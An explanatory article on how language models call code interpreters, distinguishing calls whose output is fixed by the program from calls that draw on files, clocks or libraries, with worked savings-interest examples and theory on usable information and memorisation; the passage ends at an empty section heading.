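# Code interpreters as execution tools: what a language model's answers depend on when it can run code

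## How a language model runs code

A code interpreter is a program that runs code written by a large language model and returns whatever the code prints. Someone who asks a chat assistant to total a column of expenses, fit a curve or draw a chart often uses one without noticing. The model writes a few lines of Python, a separate machine runs them, and the model reads the result before it writes its reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral all offer such a tool to developers. An interpreter carries out a calculation that the model has specified and, unlike a search engine, does not normally supply facts about the world. The final answer therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the run, and people can easily mistake which of the two produced a given part of it.

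### Weights and context

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At every step, the model takes in all the text so far and calculates a score for each token in the vocabulary. The software around it then adds one token to the end of the text, either the highest-scoring one or one drawn at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.

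The context is the text so far, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and everything the model has already written. The weights are the numbers that turn a context into scores. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has 116.8 billion parameters (in practice another word for weights), a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and room for 131,072 tokens of context, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

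The next token depends only on the weights, the context and the random draw. If a model names the capital of Peru and the context does not mention it, the name came from the weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The gpt-oss models' knowledge stops at June 2024, so an event from 2025 can appear in their answers only through the context or a lucky guess. A model without tools writes the digits of a product the same way it writes any other token, by scoring the candidates.

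### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a saver asks how much 2,500 dollars will grow to after 10 years at 4% a year, compounded monthly. Each month, the bank adds a twelfth of the yearly rate to the balance, including interest already earned. The balance is therefore multiplied by 1 + 0.04/12 each month, for 120 months.

Before the model can use an interpreter, something in the context has to announce that there is one. For the gpt-oss models this is the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes ahead of the user's question; OpenAI trained them to work with the Python tool or without it, depending on what stands there. The model then writes some reasoning, for instance that the monthly rate is 0.04/12 and that ten years contain 120 months. After that it writes a program, between markers that set it off from ordinary prose:

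```python
print(f"{2500 * (1 + 0.04/12) ** 120:,.2f}")
```

The double asterisk means "to the power of", and the characters after the last colon format the result with a comma between thousands and two decimal places. Nothing has calculated the sum yet. The program is still text, which the model produced token by token, like the sentence before it.

What happens next is the work of ordinary software. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, describe it most plainly. Their system watches the text as it appears, and when the marker that closes a program turns up, generation pauses. The system cuts out the code and sends it to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a faulty or malicious program can do little harm. The sandbox runs the program, which prints

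```
3,727.08
```

and the system inserts this output into the context between a second pair of markers. Generation resumes. During the pause the system keeps the model's intermediate results for the earlier text, so the model has to process only the few tokens that are new. From here on the number is part of the text from which the model computes each further token. To answer the saver, it can copy a figure that it would otherwise have had to work out.

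These systems all follow the same cycle but use different markers. *ToRL* (2025) pauses at a marker that opens an output block. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) uses the conventional fence that models learned in training to put before Python code, and appends the result after a short label. The gpt-oss models have tokens reserved for the boundaries between messages, and separate channels for reasoning, calls to a developer's functions, and the answer shown to the user.

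The interpreter returns only what the program prints and any error messages. A plain script that computed the sum and stored it in a variable would add nothing to the context, which is why *R1-Code-Interpreter* instructs the model to use Python's print function. If the model had written a caret for the power, the run would end in an error, because in Python the caret stands for a different operation that does not work on decimal numbers. The model could then use the error message to repair the line in a second cycle. Feng and colleagues return such messages to the model, and so does *ToRL*, on the hypothesis that they help the model to write correct code at the next attempt.

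The model also normally decides whether to call the interpreter. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Code execution tool*, its model Claude runs code for mathematics with many steps or large numbers, and answers directly when asked for simple arithmetic or well-known facts. If a request is borderline, the user can explicitly ask Claude to run code. Developers can use a setting to require a tool call, as in an example from OpenAI's current documentation, *Code Interpreter*.

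### Trajectories

Researchers call the full sequence, from question to answer, a trajectory. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, write it as

(q, t1, c1, o1, t2, c2, o2, ..., tN, cN, oN, a)

where q is the question, each t a stretch of reasoning, each c a block of code, each o the output of that code, and a the final answer. N counts the cycles. In the savings example N is 1: t1 is the remark about the monthly rate and the 120 months, c1 is the one-line program, o1 is 3,727.08, and a is whatever sentence the model then gives the saver.

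The model generates every t, every c and a from its weights and everything to the left. The interpreter generates the outputs. Hwang and colleagues describe it as deterministic, meaning that the same code gives the same result. That is true of the savings program but not of every program, since some draw random numbers or read the clock. Also, if the interpreter keeps its variables between runs, o2 depends on c1 as well as c2.

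Once the program has run, o1 is fixed at 3,727.08. But the last letter, a, stands for new text that the model writes, and the model could round the figure, miscopy it or write a different one.

One cycle is also fewer than usual. On competition mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model that Hwang and colleagues trained made an average of 6.1 calls per trajectory, and a comparable earlier model made 11.1. Because of the random draw, one question can lead to many different trajectories, some ending in a right answer and some in a wrong one. Feng and colleagues therefore ran their competition problems 32 times and reported the average.

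### From prompting to built-in tools

The first versions, published in November 2022, were simpler. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked examples into the context, with the solutions written as programs, and had OpenAI's Codex model continue the pattern without any change to its weights. A Python interpreter ran the finished program once and the result was the answer, so a was the same as o, and the model usually never saw it. (Chen and colleagues did feed the result back for one set of multiple-choice questions, where an output of 2.05 hours still had to be converted to a time of day.) SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on 23 March 2023 that OpenAI's new plugins for ChatGPT included one with access to Python, and TechCrunch described a firewalled sandbox with disk space, to which users could upload files.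 In July OpenAI opened it to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI launches Code Interpreter plugin* (2023). By 2025 models were calling the interpreter in the middle of their reasoning. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes them as using Python to analyse data during their thought process, and ReTool and ToRL trained openly available models to make such calls by rewarding correct final answers.

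As in 2022, the model still has to formulate the problem correctly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that PAL moves the arithmetic out of the model but does not guarantee that the program formulates the problem correctly. The same is true of the longer trajectories. In the savings example, the model chose the 0.04/12 and the 120, and the interpreter did the exponentiation.

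### What an interpreter offers in late 2026

Commercial interpreters now run code on small rented computers, whose limits determine what a model can do with them. Most accept files. OpenAI copies any file in the model's input into the container, the virtual machine on which the code runs, and the code can write charts and spreadsheets there for the user to download. Anthropic accepts spreadsheets, images and text files, and gives each container 5 GiB of disk space. A program can go through a very large table in the container and print a single number, and only that number has to fit into the model's context. Google's *Code execution* is stricter and produces an error if a file exceeds the model's context window.

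The container comes with libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Anthropic's container has Python 3.11 with the usual packages for statistics, symbolic algebra and plotting. Google's libraries range from pandas, for tables, to one for chess. The model cannot install more in either container.

Google stops a program after 30 seconds and lets the model rewrite its code up to five times after an error. Anthropic limits each piece of Python to 90 seconds in a mode that lets the code call the developer's other tools. In the newest version of the tool, the model is told about this limit and can plan around it. OpenAI offers containers with 1 to 64 GB of memory and charges more for the larger ones.

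Services differ most in what they keep between requests. An OpenAI container expires after 20 minutes without use, and its files and variables can't be recovered. A developer can reuse an Anthropic container within 30 days of its creation by requesting the same one again; its files survive, and in newer versions of the tool Python's variables can too. xAI's *Code Execution Tool* keeps nothing in the sandbox between requests. When a service does save state, an answer can depend on it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a first request has Claude write a random number to a file, and a second, separate request has it read the number and square it. In the second request, the number enters the context only when the code reads the file and prints it, because the number is in neither the weights nor the question.

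Developers usually receive the parts of a trajectory separately. Google's interface returns the model's text, its code and the code's result as distinct items, and Mistral's *Code Interpreter* adds each run's start and finish times.

The sandbox usually has no network access. Anthropic disables internet access, and xAI blocks contact with external networks. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* also blocks it in the sandbox it provides for agents, meaning models that carry out longer tasks on their own. OpenAI calls its container a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", but its page on the tool does not mention the network. Oracle's *Code Interpreter*, a service that follows OpenAI's interface, rules out external access. A sandbox without network access is enough for the savings question, which contains every number the program needs. It would not be enough for a saver who asked about today's rate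 at a particular bank, unless the model had another tool to look it up. Coding agents, which work on a programmer's own machine, often have more network access. For example, the sandbox in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets Claude Code users choose which network hosts the agent can reach.

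## Tools that compute and tools that inform

A language model can call a tool to calculate the saver's balance or to look up a bank's current rate. The calculation uses information the model already has, while the lookup brings in information from outside.

### Perception, action and computation

In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) define a tool as a program outside the model that the model operates by writing a function call and its arguments. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024), who survey language models built into larger software, adopt this definition and note that it is broad enough to include a request to the user, another language model, or a scratch pad for the model's own thoughts.

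Wang and colleagues then divide tools by what they do. Perception tools collect information from the environment. Their example is get_time(), which returns the current time, a fact that training cannot put into the weights. Action tools change the environment, as when make_post() puts a text on a website. Computation tools, which include translators as well as calculators, need not do either.

One tool can fall into several classes. A search engine computes when it measures how similar documents are, and perceives when it fetches them from the web. The best example in the paper is SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases. The same database software can run statements of every class. `SELECT SQRT(16) / 10 AS result` computes, taking a square root and dividing it by ten without reading a table. `SELECT name FROM data` perceives by reading a column of names, and `INSERT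 INTO data VALUES name` acts by adding to the table. A fourth statement counts the rows in each group of one table and writes the counts into another, so it computes, perceives and acts.

When Wang and colleagues list example tools by area of use, they put the SQL executor under access to knowledge and the Python interpreter under computation. They also put a function that inserts a row into a worksheet under computation, though it looks more like an action. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts whole systems into eight categories of tool, and places PAL and ReTool in only one, computation and code execution. Such labels describe what people mostly use a tool for, which is often all that a survey needs. They are less helpful to someone who wants to know where a particular number came from, because a Python program can read the clock just as get_time() can,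 and a search engine may do arithmetic.

### A test for a single call

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, write the result of a run as r = I(c), where the result r depends only on the interpreter I and the code c. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, use the same form for Python but write a search retriever as R(q, s), where q is the query and s is the state of the world, or of the search index, at the time of the call.

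The second form fits a code interpreter too, and using it for every tool gives a test:

o = E(c, s)

A tool call produces an output o = E(c, s), where c is the program or query, s is the state of the environment when the call arrives, and E is the fixed set of rules the tool applies to them. If E(c, s) = E(c, s′) for every pair of states s and s′ that the environment could have been in, c alone determines the output, and the tool acts as an execution tool. If some pair of these states would have given different outputs, the output depends on s, and the tool acts as an information tool.

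The first SQL statement returns 0.4 whatever the tables contain, while the result of the second depends on the names in the table. The same database is therefore an execution tool for one call and an information tool for the next, so each call has to be classified separately. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model with only computation tools arguably does not count as an agent, since it neither perceives its environment nor acts on it. An odd consequence is that a model with a Python interpreter could become an agent halfway through a task by opening a file.

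The formula leaves out action because it describes only what comes back to the model. To include action, E has to return a new state along with the output: (s′, o) = E(c, s). A program that writes a file and prints "done" changes s, though its output hardly depends on s. The file is then part of the state in the next call. Variables work the same way in interpreters that keep them. The output of `print(total)` depends on what earlier code assigned to `total`. If that code is still in the context, the whole series of programs can be treated as c, and the output is fixed again. But if the variable was set in an earlier request that is no longer in the context, as can happen in Anthropic's containers, printing it amounts to looking up its value.

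The distinction also requires deciding what belongs to E and what belongs to s. `print(7/2)` prints 3.5 in Python 3 and 3 in Python 2, but that difference shouldn't make division an information call. A workable convention is that E contains the rules of the language, and s contains whatever can differ between two machines that follow those rules, such as files, variables, the clock, the network and installed data. The possible states must exclude breakdowns. A machine that has run out of memory prints an error for almost any program, so if that counted as a possible state, no call would count as execution.

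### New to the model, though settled by the program

Information theory makes the difference between the two kinds of call precise. The entropy H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is the average of log 1/P(x) over its possible values, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. It measures how uncertain an observer is who knows only the probabilities. H(o | c) is the uncertainty about the output o that remains once an observer knows the program c, and it is 0 for an execution call.

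For an information call, H(o | c) is greater than zero and equals the information that the output o carries about the state s, given the call c. That information is H(o | c) − H(o | c, s), and the second term is zero because c and s together determine o. If a query could return any of eight names with equal probability, the reply carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the database. The output in the savings example, 3,727.08 dollars, carries none by this measure.

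More generally, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no function f can raise entropy: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). If information is measured instead by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, a program's output can't contain more information than the program itself, apart from a constant. Taken literally, both measures imply that running code is pointless. Finzi and colleagues trace this problem to the assumption, in both theories, that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer wouldn't need an interpreter, because it could work out the savings program's result by reading the code, but a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token.

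Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already rebuilt the theory for limited observers. They describe an observer by a set V of predictive models, the only ones that the observer can use. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average of log 1/P(y) that any model in V achieves when it predicts Y with X in view, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the same average with nothing in view. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

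I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's quantity again. If V is smaller, processing X can increase the usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computation can work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two carry equal Shannon information about, say, an enemy's plans. A reader limited to ordinary language processing can get almost no information from the encrypted text, so decrypting it creates usable information for that reader.

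Running a program, like decrypting a message, can make information usable without adding any Shannon information. Let V be the predictions that a model can make without a tool, and suppose that, after reading a program that multiplies two long numbers, the model can typically give the right product a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Then H_V(o | c) is 10 bits, although H(o | c) is zero because the program determines the output. Once the output is in its context, the model only has to copy it, so its uncertainty falls almost to zero. The run has therefore supplied about 10 bits of usable information.

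Later papers have added versions that suit interpreters better. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional form, which measures the information one variable provides about another beyond what a third already provides. For a tool call, this would be the information the output provides beyond what the program does. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a form for single cases, which can be negative when a model predicts better without the input. A faulty program could make the value negative if the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

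How much a run adds depends heavily on the program. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule that updates every cell at each step based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on 64 cells from random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using a dataset of 100 million tokens. The models soon predicted as well as possible on rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 as the researchers used more computation.

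A few lines of Python would produce any of these last rows in an instant. Because the first row determines the last, the entropy of the output given the first row is zero under all three rules, but the usable information in a run would range from very little to nearly everything there is to predict. The number of steps also matters. In a separate experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, a model did learn to predict the outcome from the first row.

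Lin and Xu give a different argument for the value of an interpreter. They imagine a problem whose solution requires the reply of a "random oracle", a black box that returns m random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. A model that can call the oracle gets the reply in one step, while a model without access has to guess, with a 1 in 2^m chance of being right.

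The proof works, but the oracle is an information tool by the test o = E(c, s). Its replies come from a store of random bits that no program contains, so each new one carries m bits in Shannon's sense. Lin and Xu offer the oracle as an idealisation of functions such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 256 bits that look random. But SHA-256 is a published algorithm whose output follows from its input, and a model with enough room could in principle work through the steps in writing. Extending the argument from the oracle to a Python interpreter requires the further point, made by Xu and Finzi and their colleagues, that a fixed output can look random to an observer with limited computing power. Lin and Xu call determinism "a convenience, not a necessity". They do not need to separate tools that compute from tools that inform, because their conclusion that tools make additional answers reachable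 covers search engines too.

The same idea appears in physics. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that a deterministic transformation can reveal structure that a limited observer could not reach before. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) describes quantum states that such an observer cannot compress even though their ordinary entropy is negligible.

### Remembered facts, files and pictures

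If the code c alone determines the output, then any information about the world in the output was already in c. Bai and colleagues write the code as c = f(q, h), where q is the question, h is the reasoning so far, and the weights determine the function f. A fact in the program that appears in neither q nor h must have come from the weights. Asked for the capital of Peru, a model could run `print("Lima")`. The name would come back as tool output, but it would still be parametric knowledge. The source of a fact can be harder to notice in a longer program. Suppose a model computes income per head using a population figure from memory. The call is an execution call and the division is correct, but if the figure is ten years old, the result is out of date.

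A call that reads an uploaded file, by contrast, is an information call. If a program opens a spreadsheet and prints the total of a column, the same code would print a different total for a different spreadsheet. If the user had instead pasted the column into the message and the model had copied the figures into its program, c would fix o and the call would count as execution, even though the figures and the total are the same. The difference matters because the model may miscopy a figure, whereas a program that opens the file reads the figures directly. Also, anyone can repeat the calculation from the program alone if it contains the figures, but otherwise they need the file.

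Image tools are harder to classify. According to OpenAI, its current interpreter can crop, zoom and rotate images for the model gpt-6-astra. A crop depends on the image file as well as on the coordinates in the program, which makes it an information call, but the model may already have had the whole image in its context. The relevant quantity is then H(o | c, context), the uncertainty that remains for an observer who has both the program and the context. If the model received every pixel, this is zero, so the crop adds no Shannon information and any improvement in reading a distant road sign comes from usable information. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about pixels and the features that a neural network computes from them. If the service shrank the image before passing it to the model, the crop could contain detail that the model never received, and would then add Shannon information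 too.

### Clocks, constants and packages

The system clock is the easiest of the disputed cases. A program that prints the current date is an information call, just like get_time(), because its output will be different tomorrow. It works even in a sandbox with no network connection, so cutting off internet access is not enough to make an interpreter a pure execution tool.

Installed libraries are harder to classify. SciPy, a Python library of scientific routines, includes a table of physical constants recommended by an international committee, CODATA. In an older version of SciPy, the table holds the 2018 values, according to the documentation. In a newer version, according to the source code, it holds the 2022 values, which the US standards institute, NIST, publishes as *CODATA Internationally recommended 2022 values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*. The recommended electron mass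 differs between the two sets from the ninth significant digit onwards, so a one-line program that prints it can give different outputs depending on the SciPy version.

The convention that puts installed data into s classifies the call as an information call. This seems the better description, because physicists had to measure the value, and the program contains only the constant's name and gets the value from a table on the machine. If the library were treated as part of E instead, c would fix o for any one version, and the call would count as execution. Few users would notice the difference in the ninth digit. But if a model had misremembered the electron mass, a program that spelled out the value could be badly wrong, while one that named the constant would still get the measured value from the library.

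A single line of code can move a program that generates random numbers from one class to the other. According to Python's documentation, the random number generator starts from a seed. If the program supplies a whole number as the seed, the generator uses it directly, and the same program gives the same sequence each time. Without one, Python uses randomness from the operating system, or the time if the system offers none. *Using the seed*, part of a University of Vermont programming textbook, traces the default seed back to hardware sources that the operating system draws on. An unseeded program's output therefore varies with s, so it counts as an information call under the test. The output reveals only which number came up, but Shannon's measure counts bits whether or not they are about something.

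Finzi and colleagues distinguish how unpredictable data is to an observer from how much learnable structure it contains. They consider pseudorandom generators that meet the strict definition used in cryptography and stretch a seed of k random bits into a longer sequence of n bits. The sequence's Shannon entropy is only k, but they prove that its entropy is nearly n for an observer restricted to polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Their measure of learnable structure, epiplexity, stays close to constant however long the sequence becomes. Python's standard generator does not meet the cryptographic definition and is documented as unsuitable for security, but a model could hardly predict its output by writing out the steps.

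In many programs, randomness affects only part of the output. A program that estimates pi from a million random points prints a value between about 3.138 and 3.145 in 19 runs out of 20. The program determines the first digits, but the rest depend on which points are drawn. H(o | c) describes such output better than a yes-or-no test because it varies by degree.

Downloading a package is both an action and a way to get information from outside. The program names a package and receives code that other people wrote, usually in whichever version the server offers that day. The results of later programs in the same container can then depend on that code. Whether a program can download packages depends on settings that can't be inferred from the product's name. Anthropic keeps its tool for developers offline, but when it added file creation to its Claude apps in September 2025, the programmer Simon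 Willison noticed a warning at the end of the announcement that the feature, which also runs code, gives Claude internet access and may put data at risk. OpenAI lets developers choose the network access for the sandboxes it hosts for agents. Without an internet connection, a program's results can still depend on the files, the clock and the libraries.

### A document held as a variable

The user's question can be part of the state. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long prompt out of the model's context by storing it as a string variable in a Python environment. At the start, the model receives only the string's length, a short opening piece and an explanation of how to reach the rest. It writes code to search the string, split it and print parts of it, and the system shortens long printouts so that they do not fill the context. The run can end with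 the program storing its answer in a variable called Final, whose contents go straight to the user, so the model may never have read the full answer.

A program that prints the first thousand characters of such a prompt makes an information call because it adds new text to the model's context, even though the user already supplied all of that text in the conversation. An answer based on this text depends on which passages the code printed.

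Zhang and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary prompting, using GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a context window of 272,000 tokens. On questions that each came with 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens), GPT-5 alone scored 0% because the documents did not fit. With the documents stored in a variable and code as its only aid, it answered 88% correctly. OpenCode, a coding agent, also went from 0% to 94% when the researchers moved the documents from its prompt into a file. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from letting a program search the text, rather than from anything specific to the researchers' method.

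The method is called "recursive" because the code can call a language model on pieces of the text, in a loop if necessary, and combine the replies. In the tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered these inner calls. On OOLONG, a benchmark in which the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list before counting, GPT-5 scored 44% by reading the list directly, 36% with code alone, and 56% when the code could make inner calls. Code alone falls short because the program has to sort lines by keyword, as Zhang and colleagues saw in the trajectories of another model, Qwen3-Coder. When the inner calls could themselves run code and make further calls, GPT-5's score rose slightly, to 58%. With this second level of calls, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48% to 26%. The researchers attribute its losses at greater depth to frequent syntax errors, which spread to the inner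 calls.

An inner call puts a second set of weights inside the tool. When a program asks GPT-5-mini to label 3,000 lines and then counts the labels, Python's count is exact, but each label is a language model's judgement and might differ on another run. GPT-5-mini can also add information from its weights, correct or not, that appears nowhere in the document. The convention that puts SciPy's table into s puts GPT-5-mini's weights there too, so the call is an information call. GPT-5 receives the result as the printed output of a Python program.

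## What an answer depends on with and without a tool

A causal diagram shows what can influence what. Each part of a process is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if a change in the first can directly change the second. For a model without tools, the diagram has an arrow from the question to the answer and another from the weights to the answer. (The question here includes everything that the user and the developer put into the context. The random draw also affects whatever the model writes, but the diagram leaves it out.)

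With a code interpreter, the diagram also needs the program, the environment in which it runs, and the output:

```
question, weights                    → program
program, environment                 → output
question, weights, program, output   → answer
```

The second line is the formula o = E(c, s) in another form. If the model runs code several times, the first two lines repeat, with an arrow from each output to the next program.

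Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, drew a similar diagram for models that crop and enlarge parts of an image. There, the answer can depend directly on the question and the image, or on what the tool returns. It can also depend on the tool call alone, for example if a model becomes more confident in its first guess because it zoomed in, whatever the enlarged image contains. Similarly, a model that has written a program could guess the result from the code.

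In the diagram, arrows run from the weights to both the program and the answer, because the same model writes both. A match between the output and the answer therefore does not prove that the model used the output. If the savings program prints 3,727.08 and the model answers 3,727.08, the model probably copied the figure, but a model good enough at arithmetic could have reached it without reading the output. To find out, a researcher has to change the output and see whether the answer changes too.

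### What moves out of the weights

The interpreter replaces the weights only in carrying out the steps of the program. In 2022, Chen and colleagues gave three reasons for moving this work to an interpreter: models of the time made many arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers; they could not solve polynomial or differential equations; and they were very inefficient at repeating a step many times.

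The model still decides whether to run code. It also chooses the formula. If it compounds the saver's interest yearly instead of monthly, Python prints 3,700.61 and no error message. The model must also interpret the result. The 3,727.08 dollars is the balance after ten years, so a model that reported it as the interest earned would overstate the interest by 2,500 dollars.

How developers connect the tool partly determines how much an answer still depends on the model's weights. In *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025), small language models check candidate solutions to problems. In mathematics, the model writes a program that tests the calculations, and the program's output is the verdict, so the weights matter only before the program runs. For factual questions, the system sends the question and the candidate answer straight to a search tool, and the weights matter only afterwards, when the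 model judges whether the retrieved passages support the answer.

The mathematical check helped most where accurate calculation was the main difficulty. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it clearly improved a 1-billion-parameter model's results in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. Results in geometry got worse, perhaps because setting up a geometry problem is harder than doing the calculation.

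An interpreter also makes answers depend on the machine's files, installed libraries, clock and resource limits. A developer who updates the libraries in a container can therefore change a model's answers without changing the model. If the saver asks for the balance on a future date, the program may read the clock, so the answer may depend on the time zone. At six in the evening in Los Angeles, a container set to Coordinated Universal Time already has the next day's date. A program that finishes in a large container may fail in a small one.

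The original savings program avoids nearly all of this because it uses no files, libraries or dates, but its answer does depend on the 4% figure.

### Three sources for one interest rate

The savings program can be written with the rate on a line of its own:

```python
rate = 0.04
print(f"{2500 * (1 + rate/12) ** 120:,.2f}")
```

Suppose three savers ask what 2,500 dollars will grow to in ten years. The first states the rate, 4%, in the question. The second uploads a file containing 0.04, and the model changes the first line of its code to `rate = float(open("rate.txt").read())`. The third only names a bank and asks about its savings account. The model has no way to look up the rate, so it types 0.04 from memory.

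All three programs print 3,727.08, and the arithmetic is equally reliable in each. But in the diagram, the 4% comes from the question for the first saver, from the environment for the second, and from the weights for the third.

If the bank has cut its rate to 3% since the model's training data ended, the correct answer for the third saver is 3,373.38 dollars, about 354 dollars less than the program's output. The first and third programs are identical, and so are their outputs, so someone who saw only the code and the result could not tell which one used an outdated rate. They would have to read the third saver's question and notice that it contains no rate.

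The second saver's file may also be out of date, though its owner can open it and check. If it gives the rate as 4 instead of 0.04, the same program prints a balance of about 2.5 quintillion dollars. The interpreter reads the file as instructed, but the model wrote the program for a decimal fraction and the file contains a percentage.

Programs often contain facts the model remembered, and many of these are harmless. In one of the examples that Gao and colleagues used for PAL, the task is to count the vegetables among a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges. The program lists only the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds them up to seven. The items aren't labelled as vegetables in the question, so the model took this from its weights. On a thousand such questions, PAL was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 73.0%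 when the same model reasoned in prose. What counts as a vegetable rarely changes, so relying on memory for it is safer than for a bank's rate, which can change at any time.

### What the weights have to store

Two theoretical results from 2025 describe how much less a model has to memorise when it has a tool. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues studied facts that a model can look up in a database. Kang and colleagues studied sums that a model can check with a tool.

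| | Houliston and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recall facts about people | Judge whether a + b = c, with a and b below M |
| Tool | A database | An exact check of the sum |
| Without the tool | The number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts | The weights must hold on the order of M³ bits about the training data |
| With the tool | A fixed number of parameters is enough for any number of people | The weights need to hold none |

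For Houliston and colleagues, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. They find the lower limit by counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings of its weights. If attribute a has |V_a| possible values, the number of different ways to fill in the facts about N people is the product of all the |V_a|, raised to the power N. A model without tools needs a different setting of its weights for each of these ways, because one setting produces only one set of answers. Taking logarithms gives

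P ≥ (N/b) × Σ log₂|V_a|

where the sum runs over the attributes.

Their test data had four attributes per person: birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), current address (213) and occupation (100). That comes to about 31 bits per person, or an average of 7.8 bits per fact. They cite evidence that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice, which would mean roughly four parameters per fact. The small models they trained from scratch needed about eight parameters for each additional fact to recall at least 95% of the facts.

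In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Hazy Research constructed MLPs (a type of network found inside language models) that store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. This matches the theoretical minimum when the number of possible values grows with the number of facts.

With a database, the model only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, write a query, copy the name into it, and copy the value from the reply. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do this with at most eight blocks of layers. The number of parameters it needs depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people. In their experiment, the model size needed stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, models memorised them even though they had the database, and did badly when the researchers replaced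 it with a new one.

Larger models also lost some of their earlier ability when they memorised new facts. The researchers taught up to 50,000 facts to existing models with as many as 8 billion parameters, then tested them on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Scores fell noticeably, especially for the smaller models. Models that instead learned to query the database kept almost all of their earlier ability, although they take longer to answer because each question requires a call.

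The proof is about an information tool. A Python interpreter without files or a network connection has no database of birthplaces, so it does not remove the limit. In slides for a March 2026 talk on the same work, Odonnat (2026) lists a Python interpreter among the possible extensions.

The *T1* result, by contrast, is about an execution tool. The model receives three whole numbers and has to judge whether the first two add up to the third. If a and b are below M, and c can be anything up to 2M − 2, there are about 2M³ possible combinations, or 2 billion for M = 1,000. The training set X contains roughly that many examples, drawn at random and labelled true or false. Kang and colleagues state that, without a tool, any learning method that comes close enough to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

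I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³)

Here θ is the weights, P is the distribution of the data, and I is mutual information, the number of bits the weights contain about the particular training examples. Ω(M³) means at least some constant times M³. With the tool, I is zero because the verdict is right whatever the training examples were, so the weights do not need to depend on them.

The zero depends on the assumption that the tool is exact and the model always uses it correctly, so it doesn't include whatever the model has to learn to write the check.

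The M³ requires a stronger assumption, that the model memorises the verdict on each combination separately. The bound comes from *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, in which Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved that for some prediction problems, every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in a large part of its training data. Their problems are variants of predicting the next symbol and of sorting examples into clusters. Addition is different because it follows a short rule. Even a table of every sum has only M² entries, which for M = 1,000 takes about 11 million bits, far fewer than 2 billion. If someone built the rule for carrying digits into a model's weights, the model would need no information from the training examples, just like a model with the tool. Kang and colleagues call their setting simplified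 and idealised, and the M³ is best read as the amount a model must store if it learns addition in an especially wasteful way.

Their own experiment suggests that models do more than memorise. Two Llama models checked calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers, where half of the results given were wrong by up to 5%. The 1-billion-parameter model did much worse as the calculations got longer, but writing code largely solved the problem. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate without code. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten three-digit numbers, so it can't have memorised the results and must have followed some kind of procedure.

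That procedure often differs from the one children learn at school. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes research in which models relied on superficial patterns and had particular trouble with the middle digits of a result. Models could also identify the first digit but fail on the last, although the last is easier to work out.

The two theorems therefore describe different problems. A stranger's birthplace can't be worked out from a rule, so it has to be stored, either in the weights or in a database. A model can in principle work out a sum from its numbers, though it may do so unreliably. For the third saver, the interpreter only does the sum. The 4% is still a stored fact, and because the bank can change it after training, extra parameters would not keep it up to date.

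### An early test with large numbers

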